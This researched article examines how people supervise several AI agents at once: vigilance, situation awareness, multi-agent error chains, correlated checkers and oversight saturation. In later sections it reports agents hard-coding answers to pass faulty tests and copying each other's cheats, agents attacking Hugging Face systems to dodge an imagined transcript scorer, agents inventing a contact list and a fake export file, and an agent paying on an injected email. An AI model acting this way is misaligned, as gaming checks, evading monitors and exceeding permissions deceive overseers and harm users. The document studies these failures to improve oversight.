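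The researchers tested the tool with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it, in varying order. Without the tool, they could open as many sessions as they liked. Two tasks in each set changed the same file, and another two had to be done one after the other.

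| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they thought they could comfortably supervise | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

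With the tool, developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. Some of the gain may be understated, since 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tasks with the tool and had nothing left to do. Ratings for control, redirecting agents and trust in the agents' work did not improve significantly. Nine developers said the tool made no difference to how easily they could verify the work.

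In terms of the formula, the tool seems mainly to have reduced unnoticed waiting and the time needed to regain context. It also helped people avoid giving conflicting tasks to different agents. The experiment tested all the features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. More importantly, the developers did not have to review or merge the code, and the researchers checked only that reported tasks matched real changes in it. A supervisor responsible for the code's quality would have needed more time for each agent.

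Some developers also felt more detached from the work. One said that keeping track by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing, and another admitted to "not thinking as hard" with the tool. This may do little harm in a 20-minute session, but over weeks, a supervisor who knows less about the code could take longer to step in when something goes wrong, which would raise interaction time again.

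### Where the formula fails for AI agents

Crandall and colleagues could measure neglect time because they tested robots many times in similar mazes. A supervisor who gives an agent a new task does not know whether it will stop with a question after two minutes or work for an hour on a misunderstanding. An average from earlier tasks may not apply to the next one, and the agent itself may change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent that keeps memories between sessions is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. The supervisor can set a time limit or require the agent to stop at certain points, but has to guess how long the agent will work correctly.

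The formula also makes longer runs look better than they are. An agent that writes for two hours leaves much more to read than one that writes for 20 minutes, whereas a robot that drives for longer doesn't necessarily need more attention at the end. If an agent's work takes 4 minutes to check after 20 minutes, it may take 24 minutes to check after two hours. Fan-out is six in both cases (20 ÷ 4 + 1 and 120 ÷ 24 + 1). Longer runs raise fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than the work.

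If a supervisor skims the work and spends 2 minutes on each agent instead of 4, the formula gives 11 agents instead of 6, although the agents are no better than before. The higher figure is misleading when bad work isn't obvious, because neglect time ends when performance falls below an acceptable level, and someone has to be able to see that it has fallen. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that a robot heading quickly towards its target looks effective even if it is driving into a dead end. An AI agent can also report that it has finished. A silent defect, meaning an error in finished work that raises no alarm and passes the visible checks, may never count as a fall in performance. The laboratory agent that let one fruit fly stand for a whole group would have appeared to have a very long neglect time.

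The formula also requires that no system's work depends on another's. Crandall and colleagues tested this by measuring how 13 people managed a task while also doing a secondary one. They used the results to predict how teams of three robots would do, then gave such teams to 24 other people. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people stationed the robots in different areas and ignored those with no goal nearby.

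Dependence between AI agents can also make supervision harder. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping changes had taken longer than doing the tasks one after another. If one agent uses another's faulty result, the supervisor has to correct both, and the time this takes can't be attributed to either agent alone. Four agents form six pairs whose work might conflict, while six agents form 15.

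There is also no reason to give every agent the same amount of attention. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that a person can perhaps supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, and so must decide which agents and actions deserve scrutiny. Like Baum and colleagues, Foster wants explicit rules for when an agent should stop and ask. Such rules can let one person supervise more agents, but an agent that does not recognise its own mistake will not stop to ask about it.

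## Attention: keeping track of several agents at once

An agent that does not recognise its own mistake will not ask for help, so the supervisor has to notice the mistake. With several agents running, the supervisor has to keep watching for rare problems, know enough about each agent's work to step in, and switch between agents without losing track of the work.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

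In Mackworth's "clock test", published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps, in imitation of a radar screen, and reported the occasional double step. They had nothing else to do for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, but a telephone call in the middle of the session helped.

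Psychologists still disagree about what it is that declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to the early 1960s, when researchers began to apply signal detection theory. A person may miss a signal because they can't tell it from everything else (low sensitivity), or because they want to be surer before reporting it (a strict criterion). Missed signals alone don't reveal which has happened, but false alarms help to separate the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is

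d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Here are invented figures for someone looking for faults in the messages an agent prints as it works:

| | Faults reported | Harmless messages reported as faults | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
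| Later, if the person has become reluctant to report | 65% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Later, if the person has become worse at telling them apart | 65% | 10% | 1.7 |

The reluctant person sees an odd message and lets it pass. The other person no longer sees that it is odd.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in the 1960s that people became more reluctant to report a signal while their sensitivity held steady. Another team found that sensitivity fell, in a test where people had to respond every five seconds instead of about once a minute. Klein and Feltmate add that some people may stop looking, which is statistically hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater reluctance and lower sensitivity. The National Academies review concludes that real losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a heavy load on memory. Following the messages of several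 agents involves at least rapid events and a heavy load on memory.

In these experiments, people also detected fewer signals when signals were rare, when many harmless events surrounded them, and when events came at irregular intervals, which left no safe moment to rest. The evidence on watching several displays is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with six to 36 sources, it barely declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

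An agent that has stopped to ask a question keeps waiting, so a supervisor who overlooks the question usually loses only time. The laboratory results apply more directly to a warning that scrolls past while the agent keeps working, because a blip or a double step also disappears in a moment.

### Situation awareness

A supervisor has to do more than notice that something has happened. In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and other operators, defined situation awareness as three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

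Suppose the manager's travel agent has stopped. At the first level, the manager notices this. At the second, the manager understands that the agent is asking about a late flight and that the airline is holding the fare. At the third, the manager realises that the hold will run out at 9:30 and that the next fare will exceed the 400-euro limit. A dashboard can provide the first level of awareness fairly easily, but the other two depend on knowing the purpose of the trip.

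People who only watch a system tend to have less situation awareness and take longer to respond when they have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) attribute it partly to trust and fading vigilance, and partly to the difference between making a decision and reading someone else's. Endsley and a colleague had already tested this by giving people an expert system that handled a navigation task and then making it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The most likely cause was the shift from working out the problem to receiving an answer.

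Kaber and Endsley's own experiment used a faster task. Thirty students had to clear boxes of different colours and sizes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. There were always too many to clear, so the students had to choose. The researchers divided the work between student and computer in ten ways, from fully manual to fully automatic. In two of each student's four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times for a minute, and the student had to do the task alone. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

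In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), while the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they worked out the strategy with the computer. But removing people from carrying out the strategy also made them worse at recovering when the automation failed.

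People may not notice that they have lost track. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* describes a Macquarie University study in which volunteers drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. With automation, they rated their situation awareness higher but recognised hazards more slowly. Developers rated ParallelPilot, the tool for running several coding agents, highly for helping them notice when an agent needed them, but the driving study is a reason to treat those ratings with caution.

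The National Academies report also describes a "multitasking effect", in which automation frees people to do something else and they then stop following the automation. People who run several agents do so in order to use that freed time. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had mostly started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for one. One of them, with five or six agents running, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

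Supervisors cannot catch up by reading everything, as the estimates of reading time at Anthropic showed. Coding agents write six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, according to measurements that Long and colleagues cite. Before testing ParallelPilot, 15 of the 16 developers said they had trouble reconstructing why their agents had made particular decisions.

Supervising agents differs from flying or driving because a person can usually pause an agent and take as long as they need to understand its work. An overseer who has lost track of the work then loses time catching up, whereas a pilot in the same position could crash. Pausing does not undo an email the agent has already sent or a ticket it has already paid for.

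### Switching between agents

A supervisor who switches to another agent has to remember what they asked it to do and why, and find out what it has done since. Because the agent has kept working, this is harder than returning to a task that hasn't changed. Afterwards, the supervisor has to find their place again in the work they left.

Long and colleagues' interviews show how easily developers lose track of their agents. One developer concentrated on the details of one window and then could not remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Ten of the 14 interviewees arranged their screens so they could see every active session at a glance, while the other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both groups missed updates when they turned away, even briefly. Of the 16 people in the later experiment, 14 said that switching between sessions was mentally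 taxing, and 11 had trouble recalling what their agents had already done.

It is less clear how many minutes switching takes. Long and colleagues asked developers about switching but did not time it, and the drone experiments could not separate reorientation from the rest of an operator's work. The closest figure comes from developers who finished all six programming tasks both with ParallelPilot and without it. They took 12.4 minutes with the tool and 15.9 without. Easier switching probably accounts for some of the 3.4 minutes saved, but the tool's planning screen also helped.

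The length of the waits matters too. Jack Downey, a consultant who builds automated systems with AI, told CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* that one task might take five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes, and that "you're changing gears" all the time. It is tempting to fill a 50-second wait with other work, but that is hardly enough time to get back into it.

### An hour with four agents

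The manager with a client in Lisbon now has four agents. One books travel, one researches the client's market, one drafts slides and one prepares a budget in a spreadsheet. The manager has instructed them and wants to spend the hour writing a proposal letter. The times below are invented.

| Time | What the agents do | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | All four start | Writes the letter |
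| 9:08 | The travel agent asks whether a landing at 23:40 is acceptable | Keeps writing, because the letter covers the message |
| 9:15 | | Notices the question, spends two minutes checking the time of the meeting and one answering |
| 9:18 | The travel agent buys the ticket and finishes | Writes for two minutes |
| 9:20 | The research agent finishes its summary | Takes a minute to recall the request and seven to read the summary and ask for more |
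| 9:22 | The spreadsheet agent cannot open an invoice, so it uses last year's price, records this in its log and carries on | Is still reading |
| 9:24 | The slides agent finishes a draft and waits | Is still reading |
| 9:28 | | Takes three minutes to recall what the slides should leave out and four to correct them |
| 9:32 | The spreadsheet agent reports that the budget is complete | Is still correcting the slides |
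| 9:35 | The slides agent works on the corrections until after ten | Takes a minute to recall the request and four to look over the budget, then sends it to the client |
| 9:40 | | Writes the letter |
| 9:44 | The research agent finishes again and waits | Keeps writing |
| 9:50 | | Notices the research, but the client has written to ask why one price is out of date. Spends ten minutes finding out |

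The agents took up 33 of the 60 minutes, or 55%, which is well under the 70% at which operators in simulator studies began to perform worse. The manager was not overloaded by that standard but still made a mistake that reached the client.

The manager's monitoring failed three times. The travel agent's question went unnoticed for seven minutes and the second piece of research for six, but these lapses only caused delays. The log entry at 9:22 mattered more, and the manager never saw it. Watching the logs continuously might have caught it, but then the letter would not have been written. By 9:22 the manager would also have been watching for more than 15 minutes, and at least half the usual decline in vigilance happens in the first 15.

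The manager's lack of situation awareness caused trouble at 9:35. The manager saw that the budget was finished and the total was plausible, but did not know where one of the prices came from, and so could not foresee the client's question. Anyone filling in the spreadsheet by hand would have noticed the missing invoice. When the client asked, the manager had to learn how the agent had built the budget before looking for the error.

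Recalling requests took the manager five minutes in all, not counting the effort of getting back into the letter twice. The two minutes of writing after 9:18 were probably not very useful.

Running one fewer agent would have shortened the queue, but the log entry would have been just as easy to miss. Asking the spreadsheet agent to stop whenever it could not open a document would have caught the error but added another interruption. A supervisor who adds many such stops may end up approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

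### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the researchers asked respondents who used AI whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Fourteen percent said yes. The researchers called this fatigue "brain fry". People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

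People who reported "AI brain fry" had 33% more decision fatigue than those who did not, and reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones (UNLEASH, 2026). *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 34% of them intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the others. Work that required a lot of AI oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload.

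Respondents reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools. With four or more, their self-reported productivity "plummeted", in Rogelberg's words, whereas Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* says only that further tools reduced the gains. These results can't be compared directly with the two to four agents that most of Long and colleagues' developers ran, because the survey counted tools, and someone can use four tools one after another in a day or run six agents inside a single tool.

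This survey can show that a noticeable minority of workers recognise the experience, most often in marketing and least often in law. Its evidence about causes is much weaker. Respondents answered only once, so we can't tell whether using a fourth tool made people less productive or whether people who were already struggling tried more tools. People with the most demanding jobs may both use more AI and be more tired. The wording also built in the cause, because respondents were asked about fatigue from too much AI instead of about fatigue in general, with AI use measured separately.

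The error figures depend on what people remember, and a tired person may remember more mistakes or judge them more harshly. The percentages also don't show how many errors people made. At most 208 respondents (14% of the whole sample) reported brain fry, so comparisons between job types rely on small groups. BCG also advises companies on how to adopt AI, and its researchers propose redesigned jobs and better training, which are close to what consultancies sell. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it does not make the findings wrong. Julie Bedard, the BCG partner who co-wrote the study, told CBS News that the result was an "early warning sign", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

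The same survey found that people who used AI to spend less time on routine and repetitive work reported lower burnout. Bedard and her co-author Gabriella Kellerman distinguish burnout, which builds up through chronic work stress, from brain fry, a more immediate strain, so one person could have less burnout but more brain fry. Fatigue was lower where managers made time for questions about AI, and higher where employees believed the company expected more output because of it. These findings have the same weaknesses as the alarming ones, since people with considerate managers may be less tired for other reasons.

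Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, followed a US technology firm of 200 people for eight months, which gives a better view of change over time but covers only one employer. Rogelberg reports that AI tools increased employees' workload there and that more burnout followed. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how people use the time they save. Handing over a repetitive task leaves a person with less to do, unless they use the time to start more agents that they then have to supervise.

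## When the tools act on one another

The agents discussed so far mostly work separately, so one agent's mistake stays in its own work until the manager deals with it. Many people now connect their agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's instructions. The manager then has to keep track of the exchanges between agents as well as each agent's work, and nobody reads most of those exchanges.

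### A wrong date

Suppose it is March 2027 and the manager has connected an email agent, a calendar agent, a travel agent and an agent that writes a daily summary. The Lisbon client's assistant, who works in New York, proposes a meeting on "Tuesday, 4/6, at 10". Americans put the month first, so this means 6 April, but the email agent reads it as 4 June, replies "That works, see you then" and passes that date on.

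| Step | What the next reader receives | Could the manager see the error here? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's email arrives | "Tuesday, 4/6, at 10" | Yes, because 4 June is a Friday |
| The email agent writes to the calendar agent | "Client meeting, Lisbon, 4 June, 10:00" | Only by opening the original email |
| The calendar agent finds the morning free and books it | "Friday 4 June, 10:00: Lisbon" | Only by remembering that the email said Tuesday |
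| The travel agent buys a non-refundable ticket | A flight landing on 3 June, for 180 euros | No, because the flight fits the calendar |
| The summary agent reports | "Lisbon trip arranged, 220 euros under budget" | No |

Only the email agent made a mistake. The others acted correctly on the information they had, and the low price, which is partly due to booking three months ahead, even looks like a good sign. The manager has to approve non-refundable tickets, but the flight, price and calendar entry in the approval request are all consistent. To find the error, the manager would have to open the original email, which is the job the email agent was supposed to take over. The manager finds out on 6 April, when the client rings to ask where they are.

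An accurate message can cause the same trouble if it leaves something out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on correctly but doesn't mention where the contractor lives. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

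### The arithmetic of hand-offs

If each hand-off is right 98% of the time, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so nearly one chain in five contains an error. With twenty hand-offs, the chance falls to 67%. For a chain of ten to be right 98% of the time, each hand-off would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. It can be quite accurate. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a team of ten agents succeeded only if all ten acted correctly. With one model, each agent was right 96% of the time, which predicts a team success rate of 66.5%, and the observed rate was 68.9%. The paper also reports a case where the calculation would have greatly overestimated the team's success. As teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents grew, each agent's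 accuracy fell from about 89% to 15%, because the agents gathered less information for each other and increasingly protected their own rewards. A success rate measured on a small team may therefore not hold for a larger one.

Later agents could make the chain more reliable by catching mistakes, but they often fail to do so. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied a single hand-off in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct the sender but still tended to adopt the sender's specific wrong answer. In the group discussions that *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) analysed, agents followed their peers' harmful answers 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the task.

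Checking only at the end of the chain doesn't help much either. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a series of agents that extracted, rewrote and combined information. Without any checking, 60.7% of the false claims survived to the end, compared with 58.4% with a check on the final output. The earlier agents had already removed the details a checker would have needed, just as the email agent dropped the word "Tuesday".

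### Checkers that miss the same errors

An obvious response is to add a second checker. If each of two checkers misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still get through. Most pairs fall somewhere in between, depending on the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same errors:

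share that both miss = 0.1 × 0.1 + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for AI models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers already knew which was better. The table applies their correlations to the two checkers.

| Checkers | Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
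| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Ten judges based on smaller, freely downloadable models (average pair) | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (average pair) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 10% |

The three leading models were each right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote among them would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93% of the time. Choosing leading models from different companies made little difference, as they shared about as many errors as three Google models did. When a leading model was paired with a weaker one, their errors were much more independent, but the weaker model also made more of them.

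Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to make the same mistakes, based on a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

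Groups of agents do even worse when all of them use the same model. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group was slightly less accurate than one agent alone.

A person is likely to have different blind spots from an AI checker, which is a good reason to involve a person. That advantage disappears if the person sees only what the AI checker sees. For example, neither can find the June error by looking at the calendar.

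### What goes wrong between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study how seven systems of cooperating agents handled more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design of the tasks and roles, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking of the result. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents. Agents acted against their own stated reasoning, wandered off the task, failed to ask for clarification or withheld information that another agent needed.

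The date error involves all three groups. Nobody told the email agent how to treat ambiguous dates, the agent neither asked about the date nor passed on the weekday, and no agent compared the finished trip with the original email. The proportions may have changed since the study, which used older models such as GPT-4o. They also measure how common each type of failure is among failed runs, not how often systems fail.

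*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification, limited to communication. It allows several labels for each run because failures often have more than one cause. The researchers studied only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so they cannot say how often the same lapses occur in conversations that end in a correct one, which anyone using a lapse as a warning sign would need to know.

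Agents can also mislead each other without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a version of Claude to look it up. Claude created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake.

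Permissions can pass between agents too. The manager gave the travel agent a payment card and gave the email agent none. If a stranger emails to say that the hotel needs a new deposit, the email agent may pass this on, and the travel agent may pay because the request came from another of the manager's agents. Security engineers would call the travel agent in this case a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Reid and colleagues consider AI agents especially prone to this problem, because developers generally don't train models to question whether an instruction has proper authority. Each agent's permissions looked sensible on their own, but anyone who can email the manager may now be able to spend up to 400 euros.

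### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether agents copy each other's misconduct. The paper reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that would be run against a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

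In some experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling lone agents that their programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests led 30 out of 68 to cheat, even without a cheat to copy.

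The cheating agents passed every test, while the honest ones failed or stopped to report a problem, so a supervisor watching a dashboard would have got the wrong impression.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI agent using the same model as the workers read their code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so a checker does not always share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 34% also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

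Vaid's explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents could also see in the record the only method that passed, which could explain why many copied cheats that had been rejected. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better when they came early. After a warning, 20% cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it had. A manager who corrects a bad result on Friday may be too late to influence agents that have been building on it since Wednesday.

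Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. When agents went straight on to a second problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

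The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. The experiments were also unusual because agents could not pass without cheating. Ordinary work can create similar pressure, for example if the manager asks for a flight under 400 euros when there isn't one, but Vaid tested only programming problems.

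### More agents, less agreement

A team of agents can also become less accurate as it grows, according to NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), which announced a study with Harvard University in July. Pavlova and Tanaka's *Flag Game* (2026) describes the experiment in full. Each agent sees only a small, randomly chosen piece of a country's flag. The agents exchange guesses in pairs, and the researchers measure how many end up naming the right country.

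Accuracy rose as the number of agents grew from 4 to 16, levelled off at 32 and then declined up to 128. In one game, four agents did not have enough evidence to identify the French flag. Sixteen agents agreed on France, but 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes.

Larger groups collect misleading as well as useful evidence. Suppose 20% of the pieces clearly show France, 2% wrongly suggest Peru, and the rest are inconclusive.

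| Agents | At least one has clear evidence for France | At least one has evidence for Peru | Evidence for France and none for Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 8% | 55% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% | 71% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 73% | 27% |

Agents with strong evidence tend to keep their opinion and repeat it, while undecided agents copy what they hear. In a large group, each opinion usually has at least one agent that won't give it up. This explains the splits, but to reproduce the fall in average accuracy, Pavlova and Tanaka also had to assume that undecided agents accept one answer more readily than the other.

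The best number of agents will differ for other work. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes the peak at 16 as specific to the task, model and way of communicating, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about agents in real use. The runs behind the peak used GPT-4o, now an old model. Other experiments also find limits, but at different team sizes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

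Small groups in the Flag Game more often agreed on a wrong country. Pavlova and Tanaka think this may be more dangerous than a split, because a group that agrees has no dissenting view to correct it. A split also gives a supervisor a reason to look more closely, if they hear about it.

### What a summary leaves out

Few people who run a large team of agents read every agent's report; they usually have one agent summarise the others' work. In another version of the Flag Game, eight agents reported to a "manager" agent that never saw any piece of the flag and had to name the country. With the same eight agents reporting, the manager was right 57% of the time when it was GPT-5.4 and about 48% of the time when it was GPT-4o, so the answer depended on the agent doing the summarising as well as on the evidence.

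Someone who reads only the manager's answer sees one country, even if half the agents named another. A summary can also leave out how an agent reached its result. When the spreadsheet agent could not open an invoice and used last year's price instead, the log recorded the substitution, but a summary saying "budget complete" would omit it. In the Lisbon example, the missing weekday was the only evidence of the error.

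An agent that coordinates the others may notice contradictions if it sees all their work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a system that only combines final results, and cites measurements in which errors grew about four times as much when agents worked independently as when one agent coordinated them. But the human supervisor may not benefit. If the coordinating agent settles a contradiction wrongly and reports only the outcome, the supervisor is worse informed than if they had seen the two conflicting reports.

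The full record may be too long for a person to use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pavlova and Tanaka's account of an independent investigation, a few agents had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread through a message board, and the agents' efforts to avoid the imagined check helped motivate the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which would take a person nearly five working weeks to read at ten seconds each.

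### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can check. If each of the manager's four agents takes 30 actions an hour that need checking, and each check takes 30 seconds, checking would take the whole hour. The manager can still approve everything on time by spending five seconds on each action, so the system seems to run normally.

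A supervisor can be saturated without reaching the fan-out limit, because an agent can keep working even if no one has checked what it did. Reid and colleagues expect automation bias and approval fatigue to weaken scrutiny from then on, and reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through. Earlier signs may include reviewers spending less and less time on each request, almost never refusing one, or missing errors planted to test them.

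Reid and colleagues treat "oversight illegibility" as a separate problem, in which the reviewer may have plenty of time but the information is spread over several agents' records and no single log shows the whole chain. The date error was mainly of this kind. Even with time to spare, the manager would have had to connect an email, a message between agents, a calendar entry and a ticket to find it. A second reviewer would ease saturation but would see the same approval request, in which everything agreed.

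## What a supervisor has to know, and how that knowledge is lost

A reviewer with plenty of time and access to every log can still fail to recognise bad work and approve it. Supervisors need to understand the task, like the biologist who knew to average each fly's speeds before averaging across the flies. They also need to know how the agent tends to go wrong. Someone who has seen a spreadsheet agent fill a gap with last year's price, for example, will search its log for other substitutions. Finally, they need to be able to judge the quality of work beyond checking that a program runs or a total adds up. In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff, a security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

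A person may have only some of this knowledge. An accountant can know exactly what a correct budget looks like without knowing how agents fail, while someone who runs agents all day may know well how they tend to behave but know little about accounting.

### Domain expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, also tried to measure how much knowledge of the task matters. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, regardless of their profession, on a five-point scale. The rating was based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner, while an accountant who had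 never programmed counted as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce and spotted the case it got wrong.

Claude also judged whether each session succeeded. "Verified" success required hard evidence as well, such as passing tests or saved code.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
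| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts only) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, so the experts' advantage did not come simply from choosing different work. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working grasp of the subject is enough for most purposes. Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

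Experts also left Claude to do more on its own. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts, who are best able to check the work, therefore had more of it to check per instruction.

Some of the link between expertise and success comes from how the two are measured. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. Work with a silent defect that the tests missed would also count as a success, so the analysis cannot show whether programming skill helps people find such defects.

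According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in January 2026 that Claude can put together a broad overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. Claude also tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, so people need the most expertise for the work that is hardest to check.

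### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, argued that automation itself wears this expertise away. She was writing about industrial plants, in a paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left, and also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.
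2. The machine tends to fail in conditions its designers did not foresee, so the operator takes over in the hardest cases.
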